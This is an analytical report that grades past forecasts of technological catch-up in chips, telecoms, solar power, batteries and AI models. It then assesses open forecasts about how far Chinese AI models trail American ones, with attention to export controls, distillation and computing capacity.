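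The most accurate lag forecast came from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. *AI 2027* put the leading Chinese company about six months behind the leading American one in mid-2026, and the measured lag was six or seven months. It also predicted that Chinese companies would do impressive work but be held back by a shortage of computing power, which looks right. However, anyone who looked up the average lag in early 2025 and assumed it wouldn't change would have forecast the lag about as well.

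Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race. He gave no date, and Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips to China.

Very few forecasters gave a probability that can be scored. One who did was Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models. In January 2026 he put the chance of a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI and Anthropic in the next three to five years at less than 20%. A forecast of 20% will have a Brier score of 0.04 if no Chinese company does so, and 0.64 if one does. On average, it scores better than a forecast of 50% as long as the real chance is below 35%. Lin's estimate deserves some weight because he led model development at one of the companies that would have to do the leapfrogging, and he had little to gain from sounding pessimistic.

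### India, France, South Korea and the Gulf

In June 2023 an investor in Delhi asked Sam Altman whether a small Indian team with $10 million could build a serious foundation model, the large general-purpose kind behind ChatGPT. Altman said it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI at this, but that they should try anyway. Many people repeated the first part of his answer as a verdict on India. After DeepSeek released V3, some also cited its $5.6 million training figure as evidence that he was wrong, but a team with $10 million could not have bought V3's chips, let alone paid for the research that came before it. Altman's forecast has held so far. Indian companies have since trained their own models, including one with 105 billion parameters from the start-up Sarvam in early 2026, but none is near the frontier.

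France did better at first. In December 2023 Arthur Mensch, the head of the Paris start-up Mistral, said it would release an open model as good as GPT-4 in 2024. Mistral Large 2 roughly met that standard in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. China had taken 14 months. Mistral has since fallen well behind American and Chinese developers.

The United Arab Emirates had a similar experience. Its Falcon model led a popular ranking of open models in mid-2023, but by 2025 an Emirati team was building its K2 Think reasoning model on Alibaba's Qwen. The country officially aims to be a world leader in AI by 2031. South Korea's government chose five teams in 2025 to build models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. That target is hard to assess because the percentage depends on where the test's scale starts.

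A writer in American Affairs concludes that only the United States and China can bring together enough talent, data, energy and computing power to compete at the frontier. That would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, when a French start-up with a few dozen employees was keeping pace with China. The conclusion is more convincing now, because the leading companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year. It also predicts a ceiling for every other country, and that forecast could fail for the same reason as the one about China, if somebody finds a much cheaper method.

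In the table, the entries on censorship and chip controls stand for views that many commentators shared.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| China level with the world's best by 2020 (State Council) | 2017 | No equal to GPT-3 that year | Failed for language models (official target) |
| Some Chinese technologies lead by 2025 (State Council) | 2017 | Best open-weight models were Chinese | Held (official target) |
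| China is the main centre of AI innovation by 2030 (State Council) | 2017 | Still behind in 2026 | Untestable until 2030 (official target) |
| China does not pass the US within five years (Schmidt) | 2017 | It did not | Held |
| China overtakes within a decade (Lee) | 2018 | Still behind in 2026 | Untestable so far |
| China overtakes in the 2020s on current trends (Allison and Schmidt) | 2020 | Trends changed | Untestable |
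| China could lead within a decade on current trends (US commission) | 2021 | Trends changed | Untestable |
| China's victory is "a done deal" (Chaillan) | 2021 | Still behind in 2026 | Untestable until 2031 |
| Chip controls cripple Chinese AI companies | 2022 | DeepSeek's R1 close to o1 in January 2025 | Failed |
| Censorship keeps Chinese models uncompetitive | 2023 | Models avoid some subjects but are months behind | Failed |
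| China at least two or three years behind (Toner, Xiao and Ding) | 2023 | Passed GPT-4 within 11 months | Failed |
| Hopeless for a $10 million Indian team to compete (Altman) | 2023 | None has | Untestable until 2033, holding so far |
| Open French model as good as GPT-4 in 2024 (Mensch) | 2023 | Mistral Large 2, roughly | Held (company target) |
| US two or three years ahead (Schmidt) | May 2024 | China reached that level within eight months | Failed |
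| US falling behind China (Schmidt) | November 2024 | US models kept the record | Failed |
| Open model surpasses o1 within a year (State of AI) | 2024 | Updated R1, May 2025 | Held |
| Leading Chinese company six months behind in mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | Six or seven months | Held |
| Chinese lab tops a major leaderboard within a year (State of AI) | 2025 | None had held first place by mid-2026 | Untestable until January 2027, likely to fail |
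| China wins the AI race (Huang) | 2025 | Still behind in 2026 | Untestable until 2035 |
| Under 20% chance that a Chinese company leapfrogs the leaders in three to five years (Lin) | 2026 | None has | Untestable until at least 2029 |

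## Which kinds of forecast held up, and why?

The table counts the 64 graded forecasts from the five fields, first by kind and then by field. The ceiling row includes forecasts that a follower would stay small or could not make a particular product. "Mixed" means that the grade depended on the measure or that only part of the forecast could be tested.

| | Held | Held for a time | Failed | Mixed | Untestable | Total |
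|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By kind** | | | | | | |
| Ceiling | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Lag | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Takeover | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| Official target | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Sanctions or export controls cripple a follower | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Other (technologies, prices, single companies) | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| **By field** | | | | | | |
| Semiconductors | 7 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 21 |
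| Telecoms | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Solar power | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Batteries | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| AI models | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 20 |
| **All** | 20 | 1 | 25 | 4 | 14 | 64 |

Ceiling forecasts and takeover forecasts each held as often as they failed. Official targets did much worse. Governments met only one of the six that have come due, Beijing's modest goal for "some technologies" in AI to lead the world by 2025.

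The 25 failed forecasts show no overall bias for or against followers. Eleven underrated the follower, eleven overrated it, and the other three were the bets on thin-film solar panels. But six of the eleven that overrated it were targets, which governments and companies set partly to attract money and support. Without those, forecasters underrated the follower 11 times and overrated it five times. If the four open forecasts that China will take the lead in AI all fail, the number that overrated the follower will rise to nine.

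These counts can't establish how often each kind of forecast comes true, because the sample is small and hand-picked, and its entries overlap. Gupta and Wang's one claim about innovation leadership appears three times, and Eric Schmidt contributed to five of the 20 forecasts on AI. Even if the ten ceiling forecasts that clearly held or failed were a random sample, five successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The sample is better for testing claims that something can't happen, because one clear counterexample refutes such a claim no matter how it was chosen.

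Most of the ceiling and takeover forecasts that held extended something already under way. All three successful takeover forecasts were about a market where the follower was gaining quickly. The failures tended to generalize from one product to a whole industry, as when Americans who had lost the memory market expected the rest of their chip industry to follow. Most of the ceiling forecasts that held described a weakness already visible. But extrapolation isn't reliable. Roland Berger extrapolated from the 2011 battery market and missed the surge in Chinese demand.

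### What did Made in China 2025 achieve?

In 2015 the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan for ten industries, from information technology and aircraft to farm machinery. A roadmap issued with it set market-share targets for individual products. The most detailed review of the plan is *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, which the research firm Rhodium Group prepared for the US Chamber of Commerce. Many of the Chamber's members compete with Chinese companies.

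The reviewers asked whether China had come to depend less on imports and foreign companies, whether its own companies could compete abroad, and whether they led in technology. They chose at least two or three products from each part of an industry, some simple and some advanced, and compared trade figures, market shares, patents and research papers. They also surveyed American companies and interviewed people in the industries.

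China did best at reducing imports, partly because foreign-owned factories in China count towards that goal. Foreign companies had about 80% of the Chinese market for CT scanners in 2022, for example, but imports met only about 40% of demand. South Korean companies own around 62% of China's memory chip production. Someone who looked only at imports would overestimate how far Chinese companies had advanced.

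The results against the roadmap's targets were uneven:

| Product | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farm machinery made in China, by any company | 95% of the home market by 2025 | about 90% in 2023 |
| Industrial robots from Chinese companies | 50% by 2020, 70% by 2025 | 17% to 34% in 2021, depending on type; ahead of foreign companies by 2024 |
| High-end machine tools from Chinese companies | 80% by 2025 | about 15% |
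| Large airliners from Chinese companies | 10% by 2025 | 16 aircraft built |

China met many of its goals in telecoms equipment, electric vehicles and power generation. Rhodium Group also points out that the plan set no explicit self-sufficiency target for chips. Its 70% target was for basic components and key materials, so analysts who applied it to chips may have judged the government against a target it never set. If the chip target is excluded, governments have missed four of the five targets that have come due.

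It is hard to know how much of the progress came from the plan. China's share of world exports grew faster between 2015 and 2023 in most targeted industries than in other industries. But planners may have picked industries that were about to grow anyway, and some of the targeted industries had made their biggest gains before 2015. Direct grants to listed companies rose at least as much outside the targeted industries as within them, although tax breaks followed the plan more closely.

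Rhodium Group found that Chinese companies gained most where the industry needed a lot of capital, which the state-directed financial system could supply; where China had a very large market for the product, often with state support; or where the industry was new and had no established leader.

This rule excludes few industries. Advanced chips and airliners both need a lot of capital and have a huge Chinese market, yet China is behind in both. Rhodium Group also presents telecoms equipment as an industry without an established leader, but Ericsson, Nokia and Alcatel were all in the business before Huawei.

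### Will the uneven pattern last?

In *The Power of Innovation* (2026), Scott Kennedy, who studies Chinese business at CSIS, compared four Chinese industries that all had generous state support. China has done well in drugs and electric vehicles, but poorly in airliners and advanced chips. (Andrew Kennedy, who wrote about state direction, is a different person.)

The amount of funding doesn't explain the difference between electric vehicles and chips, since each received roughly $15 billion a year. Electric vehicles received an estimated $231 billion from 2009 to 2023, and chips an estimated $142 billion from 2014 to 2023.

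Kennedy thinks China does best where the technical barriers are moderate, large-scale production cuts costs, and companies can learn through many small improvements. The world makes tens of millions of cars a year but at most a few thousand airliners, so aircraft makers get much less feedback from use, and learning from crashes would be too dangerous. How established companies acted also mattered. Western drug makers worked with Chinese partners and Western carmakers hesitated over electric cars, while aircraft and chip companies guarded their technology.

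This explains more than Rhodium Group's three conditions do, but it would be hard to use in advance. It is easiest to recognise that barriers are "moderate" after somebody has overcome them, and few people in 2011 would have described the barriers in car batteries that way.

For its 2024 reviews, ITIF tried to measure innovation directly. Its experts scored 44 Chinese companies, chosen from a list of the world's 2,500 biggest spenders on research, on a scale from 1 (a complete copier) to 10 (a company at the world's leading edge). ITIF also studied nine industries (11 by another of its counts) through interviews and roundtables. It concluded that China had not taken the overall lead, but that Chinese companies would probably equal or pass Western ones in many industries within a decade or so.

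ITIF acknowledges that big research spenders are not typical companies, and it interviewed hardly any experts in China. It also defined innovation fairly generously. A product generally counted as leading-edge if it was substantially new and came out within a year of the first of its kind. An original Chinese AI model seven months behind the American frontier could therefore count as leading-edge and still confirm a forecast that China would lag.

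Rhodium Group and ITIF expect many of the remaining gaps to close, but Kennedy expects the differences between industries to last. Rhodium Group's best evidence is recent. Chinese robot makers raised their share of China's market by nearly 20 percentage points in two years, and 62% of the foreign companies it surveyed expected Chinese rivals to catch up within five to ten years. But in chips, half expected this to take more than ten years.

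Kennedy's best evidence is China's effort to build an airliner. Chinese leaders have wanted one since the 1970s, but by his account the industry has missed every deadline it set. Its C919 jet depends on Western engines and electronics, and by the end of 2024 the manufacturer, COMAC, had delivered 16, fewer than Boeing or Airbus makes in a month.

Kennedy is probably right about airliners for the next several years, but his other cases give some reason to doubt the general claim. He writes that two decades ago nobody would have predicted China's success in drugs, and that only five years ago the transformation of the car industry looked very unlikely. According to ITIF, he once called China a "fat tech dragon" because its innovation results were not keeping up with its resources. His evidence was the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries, but in the 2025 edition China ranked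 higher for outputs (fifth) than for inputs (19th).

### Testing the explanations

The next table compares products from the five fields and adds airliners as a further test. The follower is South Korea in the first row and China in the others.

| Product | How fast the frontier moves | Main source of know-how | Chokepoint | Home market | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | New generation every three years | Licences, then own research | None closed to it | Small | Took the lead in the 1990s |
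| Telecoms equipment | New generation about every ten years | Own research, bought components | Advanced chips, since 2020 | Large | Largest seller |
| Solar panels | Slowly | Bought machines | None | Small at first | Leads |
| Batteries | Fairly quickly | Phone batteries, production experience | None | Largest in the world | Leads in most types |
| Logic chips | New generation every two or three years | Bought machines, own research | EUV machines | Large | About five years behind |
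| AI models | Within months | Published research, own research | Advanced chips | Large | Six to seven months behind |
| Airliners | Slowly | Foreign suppliers | Engines | Large | Far behind |

With seven products and half a dozen explanations, some pattern was bound to fit by chance, so the table is more useful for ruling out explanations than for proving one.

Rapid technological change doesn't stop followers from catching up. South Korea took the lead in memory chips, which changed every three years, and China has stayed within months of the frontier in AI, which changes fastest of all. China is still far behind in airliners, which change slowly. This fits the simple model of catching up, in which the lag in years doesn't depend on how fast the leader advances. But a given lag is more expensive when technology changes quickly, because old products lose their value sooner.

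Whether followers could buy or read the know-how they needed explains much of why some forecasts held up better than others. Solar companies could get it by buying machines, and AI companies could read much of it in research papers. Aircraft makers can buy a finished engine, but that doesn't teach them how to make one. Buying machines is not enough on its own, though, as Northvolt found.

**Chokepoints** account for the two longest lags in the table, but they differ in how much they matter to the product. Huawei could keep its lead in networks without the newest chips, and DeepSeek could train a good model on slightly weakened ones. A chipmaker without EUV machines has no comparable workaround at the smallest feature sizes, and an airliner can't fly with a much worse engine. So a forecaster who identifies a chokepoint still has to ask how well the product works without that input.

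A large home market is neither necessary nor sufficient for catching up. South Korea exported most of its chips, and Chinese solar companies grew by selling abroad. China buys more robots than any other country and will probably account for about a fifth of new airliners up to 2040, but its manufacturers have been slow to benefit in either industry. Chinese suppliers of car antennas and telematics (the equipment that connects a car to a network) dominate at home but have barely begun to sell abroad. A large home market did help China in telecoms and batteries, where the government also steered buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

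**An established leader.** All seven products had established leaders when the follower arrived, so Rhodium Group's third condition can't explain why some followers succeeded. It may explain some cases outside these fields, such as drones. But Rhodium Group itself describes China's success in an old industry, building ships that carry liquefied gas. China's share of that market, which South Korea used to dominate, rose from 7% in 2017 to over 30% in 2024.

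Foreign controls have slowed China's progress in advanced chips, but Kennedy also believes that American pressure since 2018 forced the country to speed up its push for self-sufficiency. Both effects are plausible, and nobody knows which will be larger in the long run. Three of the four forecasts that controls would cripple a company or an industry failed, and the one that held covered only Huawei's phones. Controls can't be the main reason for China's trouble with airliners, because its airliner programs were missing deadlines long before the United States blacklisted the country's main engine maker in 2020.

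### Invention or adoption?

All these forecasts and studies are mainly about who makes or sells the best products. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that assessments of national power give too much weight to invention and too little to diffusion, or adoption. He makes the same case more briefly in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024).

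Ding's two historical cases are the United States in the late nineteenth century and the Soviet Union after the Second World War. American science was then weaker than European science, but American companies spread new machinery much more widely, and the United States became the leading economy. The Soviet Union trained huge numbers of scientists and launched the first satellite, but its factories were slow to adopt new methods and its growth faded. A forecaster who counted breakthroughs would have underrated the United States and overrated the Soviet Union. He thinks China has a similar weakness to the Soviet Union's.

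Kennedy, however, says China's manufacturers have an unrivalled ability to spread technology through society, and some recent evidence supports this. About half the passenger cars sold in China in 2024 were electric. According to Rhodium Group, China had 470 robots per 10,000 workers in 2023, more than double its 2019 figure and the third-highest rate in the world.

But both report that China's total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and capital don't explain, now grows little. If new technology were making the whole economy more efficient, productivity should be rising. Adoption may be fast in factories and cities but slow elsewhere, since hundreds of millions of rural Chinese never finished high school. Heavy investment in unneeded factories would also hold productivity down.

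Hammer and Yusuf (2020), in *Is China In A High-Tech, Low-Productivity Trap?*, had already described this combination. Toyo Keizai's *China Caught In "High-Technology/Low-Productivity Trap" Comparisons and Contrasts With Japan* adds that Japan's success in a few industries was a poor predictor of how its whole economy would do. ITIF uses Japan to argue the reverse, that low productivity at home doesn't stop exporters from innovating. The two arguments are compatible because the exporting industries are only a small part of Japan's or China's economy.

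None of the 64 forecasts is about productivity, so Ding's argument can't explain why they held or failed. It does imply that a correct forecast that China would lead in solar panels or batteries is little evidence of how its economy will grow. In his Senate testimony, Ding (2023) limited his argument to long-run economic growth and accepted that invention may be the better measure for some questions of national security.

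### What is left of the case for a ceiling?

Forecasts based on culture and schooling held up worst, because they can't explain why Chinese companies range from world leaders to laggards. Kennedy also rejects the idea that a country needs the "right" culture to innovate. Concerns about rural schools have held up, unlike concerns about the creativity of elite engineers. Poor rural schooling probably limits how widely China can use new technology more than it limits what its best companies can invent.

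The record also weakens the claim that innovation requires political freedom. The Economist forecast that China would need political reform to build globally competitive companies, which proved wrong in telecoms. The forecast that censorship would keep Chinese AI uncompetitive was also wrong. Kennedy argues from history that liberal politics may help innovation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. ITIF adds that Chinese scientists have a lot of freedom and money in fields the state favours.

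Some evidence supports the more limited claim by Abrami and her co-authors that engineers fall short where Party control is tight. COMAC hired several hundred foreign specialists, then gave them little authority and kept them apart from their Chinese colleagues. The most successful drug companies are private, and many of their founders trained and worked in the West. But airliners are also unusually difficult products, so comparing COMAC with the drug companies can't isolate the effect of Party control.

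Weak patent protection did not stop China from leading in telecoms equipment, solar panels or batteries. It may matter more in drugs, where patents account for much of a product's value. China strengthened patent protection for drug makers in 2017 and 2019, and by 2024 it was developing nearly as many new drugs as the United States. In other industries, China's patents still earn little abroad. Chinese companies received $10.1 billion in foreign licence fees in 2024, about nine times as much as in 2015 but only 6% of what American institutions received.

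State ownership makes catching up harder but doesn't prevent it. Huawei, BYD, CATL and DeepSeek are all private, and Kennedy partly blames state ownership for the trouble in aircraft. The economist Xiaolan Fu told a US congressional commission that private and foreign-invested companies in China innovated more efficiently than state-owned ones, though state companies still led in some fairly advanced industries. The clearest exception is high-speed rail, where Chinese manufacturers, most of them state-owned, had about 85% of the home market by 2009, after the government made foreign companies share their technology in return for contracts.

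The argument from tacit knowledge has held up best, and it applies even to some simple products. In 2015 China's premier complained that the country still imported the tips of its ballpoint pens. The government spent over $20 million on the problem, and two years later a state-owned steelmaker announced a solution. But China's imports of pen tips were still growing in 2023.

A lack of tacit knowledge usually delays a follower without stopping it, and how long depends on whether the people who have it will move or teach. Chinese drug companies caught up quickly with the help of scientists who had worked for Western ones. Western jet engine makers have shared much less of what they know, and China's airliners still depend on their engines.

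## How should a claim about a country's AI capability be judged today?

In late October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that by 2030 China would lead the world in eight of 17 key industries, including language models. A month later, Tom's Hardware warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind American ones. Nobody can grade either forecast yet, but many of the forecasts that failed in chips, batteries and AI had weaknesses that a reader could have noticed at the time. Six questions help to find them:

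1. What exactly will happen, and by when? Eric Schmidt's summary of Beijing's 2017 plan turned a goal for "some technologies" into a goal for all of AI.
2. Which layer does the claim concern? AI depends on chips, on computing capacity (how many chips a developer can use at once), on models, and on adoption by companies and the public. China is years behind in chips but months behind in models.
3. What is the trend or base rate? China's average lag up to 2025 predicted its lag in 2026 about as well as *AI 2027* did.
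4. Which input could break the trend? Huawei's phone sales were growing until it lost access to advanced chips.
5. What does the speaker gain from being believed?
6. What result would prove the claim wrong? A forecast that something "may" happen survives any result.

### Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast for 2030

ifeng's *彭博行业研究：中国AI大模型将在2030年引领全球* (2026), from a Chinese news site, gives the details. A team led by the analyst Francis Chan expects China to lead in the eight industries by the end of 2030. In AI hardware, from chips to optical networking parts, the team expects Chinese companies to be competitive but China not to be fully self-sufficient in chips. It also expects the United States and China to lead AI jointly, with American models perhaps keeping a slim lead at the frontier.

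So China would lead in language models while the United States might still have the best ones. Both can be true only if "lead" means something other than best performance, such as having the most users or the lowest costs.

Retellings have already changed the forecast. In ifeng's headline, Chinese models lead the world in 2030, with no mention that the lead would be shared. InternetUA's *Китай може обійти США в розвитку штучного інтелекту до 2030 року* (2026) lists semiconductors and fibre optics among the eight industries, but ifeng's version describes China as only competitive in those two. Anyone who scores the forecast in 2030 should use the analysts' own list.

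The forecast covers every layer of AI as well as industries outside it. Three of its eight areas are in new energy, where China already leads in electric cars and batteries, so much of the forecast could come true without any change in AI. The part about language models is less likely to come true. The takeover forecasts that held were about markets where the follower was gaining quickly, whereas China's lag in AI models has stayed at around seven months for years.

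Computing capacity is the input most likely to hold China back. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Chinese companies were rationing their AI services that spring. Z.ai (Zhipu) had cut sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their earlier level, and ByteDance had switched off a phone feature over the Spring Festival holiday to save chips. ifeng's *美媒最新研究报告称2030年中国将在8大关键产业领先全球* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence expected trade friction to change where Chinese industry expands rather than stop it. But this forecast preceded Washington's announcement of new limits on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad by less than three weeks.

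The analysts also thought China's skill at making software efficient would give it an advantage in low-cost AI. That advantage looked doubtful by 8 December. In tests by Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.4 from Z.ai scored 42 points and cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 and cost $1.01, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). This comparison covers only one Chinese model at one moment.

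Bloomberg Intelligence sells research to investors, who are more likely to notice a bold forecast, but it has no obvious stake in which country wins. Its analysts also warned that a price war would delay Chinese AI companies' profits, which someone promoting Chinese shares might have left out. Its record is hard to assess. According to China Daily, it forecast in 2018 that China "may" overtake the United States in its share of technology patents by 2025 and that AI-related industries "may" exceed 6% of China's GDP by 2030, but neither forecast is firm enough to score.

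The 2026 forecast could be scored as three statements:

- At the end of 2030, the best Chinese model is no more than three months behind the best American one on Epoch AI's index.
- During 2030, people outside the two countries use Chinese models more than American ones.
- At the end of 2030, China ranks first in at least eight of the 17 industries, by measures chosen now.

Three months is one reading of "slim", and it would be a real change, because the lag on that index has not fallen below about four months since 2023. The measure of use also matters, because a grader who relied on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between many companies' models, could call the forecast true four years early. Chinese models already led there in 2026, but OpenRouter leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

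### The nine-month gap

In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the gap could widen from between three and six months to nine months if American companies completely stopped distillation. The estimate comes from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, which Parekh (2026) summarises in the newsletter post *AI*.

Ahmed's headline in Tom's Hardware left out that condition. It also gave the lag as "up to nine months", so only a longer lag could prove it wrong. Neither version has a date.

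The claim is about models, and a lag of nine months is well within the range that Epoch AI has measured for them. Epoch AI's average lag is already longer than the three to six months that DeepSeek's researchers started from. In effect, they forecast that the lag would grow by three to six months. Adding that to the current six or seven months gives a lag of nine to 13 months on Epoch AI's index.

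Distillation has become harder but hasn't stopped. Chinese researchers say the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models produce text with a statistical fingerprint and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China* reports that many Chinese developers have responded by turning to Google's models. The condition in the original forecast has therefore not been met.

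Losing computing capacity could widen the gap even if distillation continues. Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through foreign data centres. Under the new American rule, existing centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, have until about mid-February 2027 to get a licence to serve Chinese customers. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses that access entirely.

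If each new model starts out equally far behind the frontier, a six-month interval between releases adds three months to a company's average lag, and a 12-month interval adds six. Doubling the interval from six months to 12 would therefore raise an average lag of six months to nine. The effect on China's overall lag would be smaller, because other Chinese companies release models in between.

DeepSeek's researchers were talking among themselves, so they had little reason to exaggerate. It is less clear why somebody told a reporter. American companies and officials who want the crackdown to continue benefit if people believe it is working.

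A version of the forecast that can be scored is "If Chinese developers lose nearly all access to leading American models' answers, China's lag on Epoch AI's index will average nine to 13 months over the following year." An average below nine months would show that the researchers overestimated the effect of losing access. The forecast can't be tested if developers keep finding ways around the safeguards.

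The headline needs a separate test, such as whether the lag averages at least nine months in 2027. The headline could easily pass that test because of the chip rule alone, so a pass would not show whether DeepSeek's researchers were right about distillation.

### What is different about AI

New AI models come out every few weeks, so an accurate claim about the gap between American and Chinese models can be out of date within a month. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best American score rose by seven points in a little over a month in late 2026 while the best Chinese score rose by one, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18. Huxiu compares that with a gap of four points in January. But Artificial Analysis changed its index after January to give more weight to private questions and long tasks, where Chinese models tend to do worse, so some of the increase since then probably comes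 from the new test.

Know-how also spreads much faster in AI than it did in chipmaking, where SMIC took about five years to follow TSMC to 7 nanometres. AI developers can learn from open-weight models and published methods, and they can learn something even from a closed model's answers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs*. By 17 October DeepSeek had released a model that benefited from distilling it, and Moonshot did the same within days, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026).

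Rivals can buy and test a solar panel or a battery, but the best AI model may be one that its developer has kept private. Comparing only released models may therefore underestimate how far a country lags behind.

AI is also starting to do the research that improves AI. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its model Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in 2026. At OpenAI, the work that AI agents did for each researcher per day rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days. Chips in the 1980s did not design their successors to this extent, so earlier industries are a poor guide to what happens next.

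### Could a small lag become decisive?

In the simple model of catching up, faster American progress would leave China's lag the same length but make each month of it a larger gap in capability. A seven-month lag now equals about eight points on Epoch AI's index. If AI researchers tripled the rate of progress, the same lag would equal about 25 points, more than the frontier has gained in the past year and a half. A country that far ahead might find and use new ways to attack computer networks before its rival could defend against them.

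China's lag would grow if it closed a smaller share of the gap each month. Closing a ninth instead of a seventh would lengthen the lag from seven months to nine. That could happen if progress came to depend on running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers, because each one needs chips. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American lab has more than 36 times as much computing capacity as DeepSeek. Parekh estimates that Nvidia is supplying more than 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026.

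There is a good case that the lag will stay small. It didn't grow when American progress sped up in 2024, and DeepSeek took only months to work out its own way of training a reasoning model. Gul points out that dozens of Chinese companies can build competitive models, so China could still compete if one or two failed. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

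Chip restrictions may also matter less over time. Experts told AFP that the new rules limit China's access to chips in the short term but give it another reason to develop its own (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026). Chow (2026) reports in *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid ‘structural challenges’* that Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong expects cheap energy and industrial uses to erode the American advantage.

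A small lag may not matter much even if it lasts. Harvard economist Jason Furman thinks being first will probably matter only in some areas (Sweet, 2026, *Who'll win AI race?*). A factory that adopts a model seven months late loses little if it uses the model well. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how Chinese developers are already competing on things other than having the most advanced models.

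The disagreement is about whether discoveries made by AI systems will leak as quickly as those made by people. If American companies used their best models only internally, Chinese developers could no longer learn from those models' answers, and the companies might stop publishing research too. But secrecy would make those companies lose sales, and employees would still change jobs and take what they know with them. China's lag will probably be under a year for the next year or two. The past record is weak evidence about later years, because AI did almost none of the research until 2026.

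The American bank JPMorganChase recommends tracking leading indicators rather than current ability. The most useful are probably how many foreign data centres get licences in February, how long Chinese companies go between major releases, and whether they can still distil the newest American models.

### Who gains from a short lag, or a long one?

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI published in the same week of July 2026 ranged from weeks to 18 months. Chow (2026), in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the lead from months to weeks. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put it at six to 18 months, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. Epoch AI's scores implied a lead of four or five months.

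The article disclosed that Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post. Liang blamed a shortage of computing power rather than talent, and his company would benefit if that persuaded anyone to give it more chips. But he was also telling customers that his products were behind, so the estimate was not purely self-serving. The same applies to Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, who said in January that the gap might be "actually widening", according to GovCon Wire.

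Chip sellers have reasons to make China look strong. Nvidia objected to new export limits in January 2025 (GigaLaw, *U.S. Imposes New Limits on Chips Sales to China*). Jensen Huang's later forecast of a Chinese victory served the same interest, because there is less reason to stop Nvidia selling to China if China will win anyway. Alibaba wants buyers to believe they can do without Nvidia. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive called its Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China.

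Governments can push judgments of a country's AI capability up or down. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, which helps to justify tighter controls. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credited the companies' efficiency. China's state-owned China Daily reported a record-low gap in October, but Huxiu, another Chinese outlet, reported two months later that the gap had widened.

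Almost everyone who makes claims about a country's AI capability has an interest in the answer, but that doesn't make their claims false. Comparing claims from people whose interests conflict is more useful than rejecting them all, and a claim that goes against the speaker's own interest deserves extra weight. Recorded Future (2025), for example, sells threat intelligence and might be expected to exaggerate China's strength, but it concluded that China was unlikely to surpass the United States in AI by 2030 and stay ahead.

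### Forecasts still open

That forecast and Bloomberg Intelligence's could both come true, because China could share the lead without surpassing the United States. Omaar (2024), in *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, thought it "only a matter of time" before China at least caught up. Omaar gave no date, so the forecast can be tested only under the ten-year rule.

The deadlines below leave out the 30% margin, except for State of AI's forecast, whose original deadline has passed.

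| Forecast | Deadline | Proved wrong if | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lab tops a major leaderboard (State of AI) | January 2027, with margin | None takes first place | None in Artificial Analysis's top ten |
| Chinese models average at least nine months behind in 2027 (Ahmed's headline, restated) | End of 2027 | The average is shorter | Six to seven months |
| China overtakes the US in AI (Kai-Fu Lee) | 2028 | American models are still best | US ahead |
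| China does not surpass the US and stay ahead (Recorded Future) | 2030 | China takes a lasting lead | US ahead |
| China leads in language models (Bloomberg Intelligence, restated) | End of 2030 | American models are used more in other countries | Depends on how use is measured |
| American lead at the frontier is slim or gone (Bloomberg Intelligence, restated) | End of 2030 | The lag is over three months | Six to seven months |
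| Under 20% chance that a Chinese company leapfrogs the leaders (Lin) | 2029 to 2031 | No single result can; a leapfrog would give a poor score | None has |
| China at least catches up (Omaar) | August 2034 | No Chinese model has matched the best American one | US ahead |
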